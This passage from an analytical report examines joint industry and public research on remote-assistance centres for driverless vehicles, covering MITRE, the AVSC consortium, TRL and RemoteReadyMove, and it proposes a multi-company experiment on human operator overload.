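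The same limitation applies to the advice on how to arrange several centres. Rudin and colleagues list nine ways organisations structure their cybersecurity centres. In a federated structure, for example, several centres work independently under one parent organisation, while in a hierarchical one a central site also provides services to the centres below it. A company could use the list to describe its options, but it would have to find out for itself which one gets help to a stranded passenger soonest.

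The review therefore supports a common vocabulary and a checklist of plausible practices. For instance, it distinguishes between approving a vehicle's plan and supplying one, which makes it much easier to compare what different companies' staff do. It contains no measured error rates, no staffing ratios tested in a vehicle centre and no comparison of named companies. A regulator could use it to write definitions or prepare inspection questions, but it would be a poor basis for a legal limit on the number of vehicles per assistant.

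Rudin and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they set out four priorities for further research:

- experiments on when remote assistants, rider support staff and shift managers become overloaded, and what that does to safety
- closer analysis of cyber threats and defences
- a common framework for measuring a centre's performance
- a comparison of central, regional and local centres

The Volpe Center's threat assessment for trucks has since begun to address cybersecurity, and the ten metrics are a first draft of the common framework. The next topic should be overload, because companies are already raising the number of vehicles per person without public evidence of what number becomes dangerous.

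### What access may cost

Through its partnership with industry, MITRE learned details that Senator Markey couldn't get by letter. Its review describes awkward room layouts and tools that developers built without measurement in mind, and the companies' replies to Markey contain little as unflattering.

But the partners gain influence over the research. They help choose the topics, and MITRE depends on them for its researchers' continued access. They are also possible customers for the benchmark analyses. The fact sheet starts from the view that automated vehicles "are on a path to significantly improve traffic safety" and expresses the hope of increasing public trust in them. Researchers can hold that view and still report honestly, but publishing a result that damaged trust would be awkward for them.

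The review's conclusions don't settle whether its partners influenced it. Its advice to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until evidence shows otherwise is unwelcome to companies that describe their assistants as optional advisers, but its rejection of request counts as a metric suits the seven companies that refused to disclose theirs. There are good arguments for both conclusions, and nothing suggests that a partner changed either. Still, MITRE could remove much of the doubt, without revealing any trade secrets, by naming the partners and stating whether they could alter the text.

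Academic researchers can avoid some of these pressures, but their work has its own limits. In *Automated Vehicle Safety*, published by the University of California in August 2026, Correa Jullian, Cohen D'Agostino and colleagues use hazard analysis to derive safety metrics for the safety drivers and remote operators of heavy driverless trucks. Without access to a company's logs, researchers can use this method to identify what could go wrong between people and a system, but they need operating data to find out how often those problems occur.

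### Guidance that every member has to accept

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) is made up of companies, so it is closer to the industry than MITRE's collaborative. SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded it. In a January SAE magazine article, Uhrinek (2024) also listed Aurora, Cruise, Lyft, Motional, Torc Robotics, Uber, Volkswagen, Waymo and Zoox as members. Markey later sent questions to seven companies, including four of those. Tesla, the only one of the seven that told him its staff may drive cars remotely, wasn't on Uhrinek's list.

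In November 2023 the consortium published a 25-page best practice on remote assistance. AVSC (2023) describes what remote assistance involves, distinguishes it from remote driving, gives examples of what might lead a vehicle to request help and lists data that an assistant may need. It is guidance for developers and reports no experiment.

The consortium publishes a best practice only if its members agree unanimously, according to SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024). With few members, it can still agree faster than many standards committees, and it had finished 13 best practices by March 2024. Unanimity also makes companies more likely to follow the practices they have approved.

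The drawback is that one company can block a recommendation that all the others would accept. If eight of nine members wanted every company to publish its rate of wrong answers, the ninth could prevent it, and readers would never know it had been proposed. The 2023 document came out eight weeks after Cruise's dragging crash, and Cruise presumably had the same power to object as the other members.

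AVSC (2026) announced a second best practice in August, this time for the staff who assist vehicles remotely. It covers their training, assessment and retraining, as well as screen design and staff well-being. It gives companies a shared baseline for work that each had largely organised by itself. They can choose whether to follow it, and the consortium doesn't license anyone. One aim stated in the abstract is to standardise how companies communicate about remote assistance so as to increase public trust. A company could increase trust just by explaining its work more clearly, without making fewer mistakes.

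The consortium's wording matters because others adopt it. Rudin and colleagues cite the 2023 document in their own definition of remote assistance. The UN working group on automated driving couldn't agree on definitions. One proposal in the group, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add the consortium's document to the official guidance as a reference, alongside European law and international standards. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a separate proposal to cite it for its breakdown of remote tasks. These are only proposals, but they show how companies' vocabulary can reach regulators who have little else to draw on.

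A shared vocabulary is useful whoever writes it, but its definitions can include conclusions that need evidence. The consortium's guidance treats remote assistance as unable to perform safety-critical functions. A regulator who copied that along with the definition would have decided the most important question, whether remote assistance can perform such functions, without any evidence.

### Research with public money

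The transport research company TRL studied remote operation as part of Project Endeavour, a British scheme to speed up the introduction of automated vehicle services. Innovate UK, a government funding agency, and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles commissioned the study. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) reports a literature review and 17 interviews. About six interviews were with developers and organisations running trials, ten were with carmakers, suppliers, trainers, researchers and others, and only one was with the group made up of regulators, public bodies and insurers.

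The interviews confirmed that companies used the same terms for different things. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues proposed their own set of terms and rated the risk of several uses of remote operation, assuming no safeguards were in place. They rated driving heavy machinery remotely in a dangerous place red, helping a vehicle round an obstruction amber, and supporting small delivery vehicles on pavements green. These ratings are based on informed judgement rather than crash data, and are most useful for deciding which trials need the closest attention.

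Endeavour started from the test vehicle of the time, which carried a safety driver and a test assistant. According to TRL's main report, *Remote operation of CAVs*, the researchers used the requirements for those two jobs to work out what a remote operator should do. This was a practical way to plan the next trials, but it assumed that a company can move the job in the vehicle to a desk, which Coventry University's 2026 review disputes. A team that had started from what people at a desk can see and do well might have designed different jobs.

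The European Union is now funding a more ambitious project, RemoteReadyMove, with €5.9 million from its Horizon Europe research programme. The project started in June 2026 and runs until May 2029. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), whose researchers ran the experiment with the puddle, leads its 14 participants. DLR's *RemoteReadyMove* lists six pilot sites in Sweden, Germany, France, Spain and Greece, where the participants will test remote operation for passenger and goods transport. They plan to publish guidelines, policy recommendations and a framework for showing that remote operation is safe.

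Split evenly, the money comes to about €140,000 a year for each participant, which would pay for perhaps one or two researchers. The pilots could still measure how often remote assistants give wrong answers, a figure that no company has published. If each of the six sites ran three vehicles for 200 days, and each vehicle needed five answers a day, the project would collect 18,000 answers. If assistants got 1 in 1,000 wrong, there would be about 18 mistakes, enough to place the true rate roughly between 0.6 and 1.6 per 1,000 but too few to compare the sites. The project would need to check every answer to find them.

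According to its project description, RemoteReadyMove "proves" that remotely supported vehicles can be safe, efficient and socially accepted. This is probably grant-application language, since the pilots have barely begun. The participants could show that they are open to a different conclusion by publishing, before the main trials, which results would lead them to advise against a given use of remote operation.

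### What carmakers' pooled data achieved

MITRE already runs a partnership that uses secret company data to produce a public result. In the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), carmakers tell MITRE which safety equipment each vehicle has. MITRE combines this data with police crash reports, which record the conditions and the people involved, and compares crashes of vehicles with and without the equipment. According to MITRE's *Driving the Future of Surface Transportation*, the carmakers receive the findings so that they can act on them.

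In November 2022, PARTS announced the results of a study of six driver-assistance features. Eight carmakers, which together held more than 65% of the American market, took part. The study found that cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead, and 53% fewer such crashes that injured someone. PARTS made these findings public without requiring any carmaker to show its records to a rival.

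The study is stronger because the police, not the carmakers, recorded the crashes. Research on operations centres could also use independent records. Companies would give a neutral body the times and places of their vehicles' stops and of each answer from a remote assistant. Cities would add records of delayed ambulances, blocked buses and calls to the companies' hotlines. Researchers could match the two sets of records to find out how long a taxi can stand still before it delays emergency crews, and whether a faster answer would have prevented the delay. San Francisco and Waymo each hold one of these sets for the December 2025 power cut.

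Hiding the companies' identities would be harder in a joint study of robotaxi centres, though. An average over eight large carmakers reveals little about any one of them, but Waymo's fleet is so much larger than Zoox's that Waymo would account for 98% of an average of the two weighted by fleet size. Zoox could also subtract its own figures and calculate Waymo's almost exactly. Researchers would have to persuade Waymo to accept that its results will be recognisable, or publish only how results change with conditions, such as how much errors rise when the queue grows.

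Averages also leave out the information most useful for preventing the next failure. *Building a Trusted Framework for Responsible Telematics Data Access* (MITRE, 2026), which deals with the data that vehicles send out, argues that many safety questions can't be answered with combined or anonymised data. In the Austin school bus case, for example, a monthly error rate would show that an assistant had answered wrongly, but researchers would need the picture and the wording of the question to work out why.

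### Four questions to ask about joint research

Before relying on a finding from any of these bodies, a regulator or journalist can ask four things. The table applies them to the two bodies that have written most directly about operations centres across several companies:

| Question | A reassuring answer | MITRE's review | AVSC's best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Several named funders, none of them dominant | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but it is an industry programme |
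| Who sees the raw data? | Researchers who can check a company's summary against its logs | MITRE staff collected data at two centres; what they could inspect is unclear | The documents are guidance and don't report operating data |
| Who can block publication? | Nobody, though companies may correct facts and remove trade secrets | Not disclosed | Any member |
| Are failures shared? | Yes, in enough detail for another company to avoid them | As general weaknesses, without company names | Members say they share lessons with each other |

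The last row of the table draws on AVSC's *Who We Are*, which also describes the members as "a unified industry voice". Sharing failures privately can still prevent crashes, and companies may be franker with each other than in public, but passengers and cities can't check whether the sharing happens.

The right to block publication probably matters more than who funded the study. Readers can judge the methods of a published study for themselves, whoever paid for it. But if a company can block publication, the studies that appear will tend to be favourable, and even perfect methods in those studies won't correct for the missing ones. The question also applies to PARTS, which calls MITRE an independent third party, although MITRE carried out the study "at the direction of" the partners.

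Public funding doesn't answer all four questions. Endeavour lists its funders on the cover, but its document history shows that the customer reviewed a draft two months before the final version. Such reviews are normal and often catch mistakes. A published list of the changes would show whether this review only corrected mistakes.

### A joint experiment on overload

A joint experiment is a good way to study when people become overloaded, the question that Rudin and colleagues put first. A company that tested only its own staff might find a limit caused by its screens that doesn't apply to people in general. If staff at four companies with different tools all began to make more mistakes at a similar load, the cause would more likely be a general human limit than the tools.

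Each company could lend 30 working remote assistants, 120 in all. They would use their usual tools, while a neutral body gave them all the same simulated scenes. MITRE has relevant experience, because in 2022 the US Department of Transportation chose it to run VOICES, a prototype platform on which different organisations test vehicles together in a virtual environment. MITRE (2022) says VOICES was originally meant to test how automated vehicles cooperate with each other and with the road, so the platform would have to be adapted for remote assistance.

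Every assistant would work at three loads. If an answer takes 45 seconds on average, a person can give 80 an hour:

| Load | Requests arriving per assistant each hour | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 32 | A quiet night |
| Busy | 64 | A normal evening peak |
| Overloaded | 88 | A surge, with a growing queue |

The neutral body would split the loads into half-hour blocks and randomise their order for each person, so that practice couldn't hide the effect of workload, as it may have in the German experiment.

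About one scene in ten would be difficult, meaning that the usual answer is wrong, such as a school bus with its flashing lights half hidden by a tree. Mistakes on ordinary scenes would be too rare for a useful comparison. Suppose assistants get 5% of the difficult scenes wrong at the light load and 8% when overloaded. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need roughly 1,060 answers to difficult scenes at each load, or about nine from each of 120 assistants, if the answers were independent. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the researchers would need somewhat more.

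Each person would need to answer 90 requests at each load to see nine difficult scenes at each, which would take a little over five hours at the desk. The experiment would take about 640 hours of assistants' time, around a twentieth of the hours Waymo's assistants work in a week. Each company would contribute only 270 difficult answers per load, too few to rank the companies with any confidence, which might make them more willing to join.

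Researchers should also record how long requests wait, because an assistant may stay accurate by slowing down. Slowing down would be safe for a taxi parked at a kerb but not for one blocking an ambulance. A smaller exercise could then put assistants, rider support staff and a shift manager in one room for a simulated power cut, with dispatchers phoning in. It would measure how long the manager takes to stop sending out new taxis, which trials of individuals cannot test.

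The companies would have to agree on the rules before anyone saw a result. The neutral body would hold the raw data and publish the plan in advance. Companies would get 30 days to point out errors and trade secrets but would have no veto. Employers would also have to promise not to use assistants' scores against them, since assistants who fear for their jobs may refuse to take part or may practise for the test.

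The error rates wouldn't apply to real streets. Assistants who meet a trick scene every few minutes will look harder for the next one than someone who hasn't seen one for a month, and they know that a mistake in the simulation can't hurt anyone. The change in error rates between loads should carry over better. If mistakes rose sharply between 32 and 64 requests an hour, companies would need far more staff than they would estimate from waiting times alone. If mistakes stayed level until the queue began to grow, the usual call-centre calculation would be a reasonable guide for ordinary hours, and companies would do better to spend extra safety money on preparing for surges.
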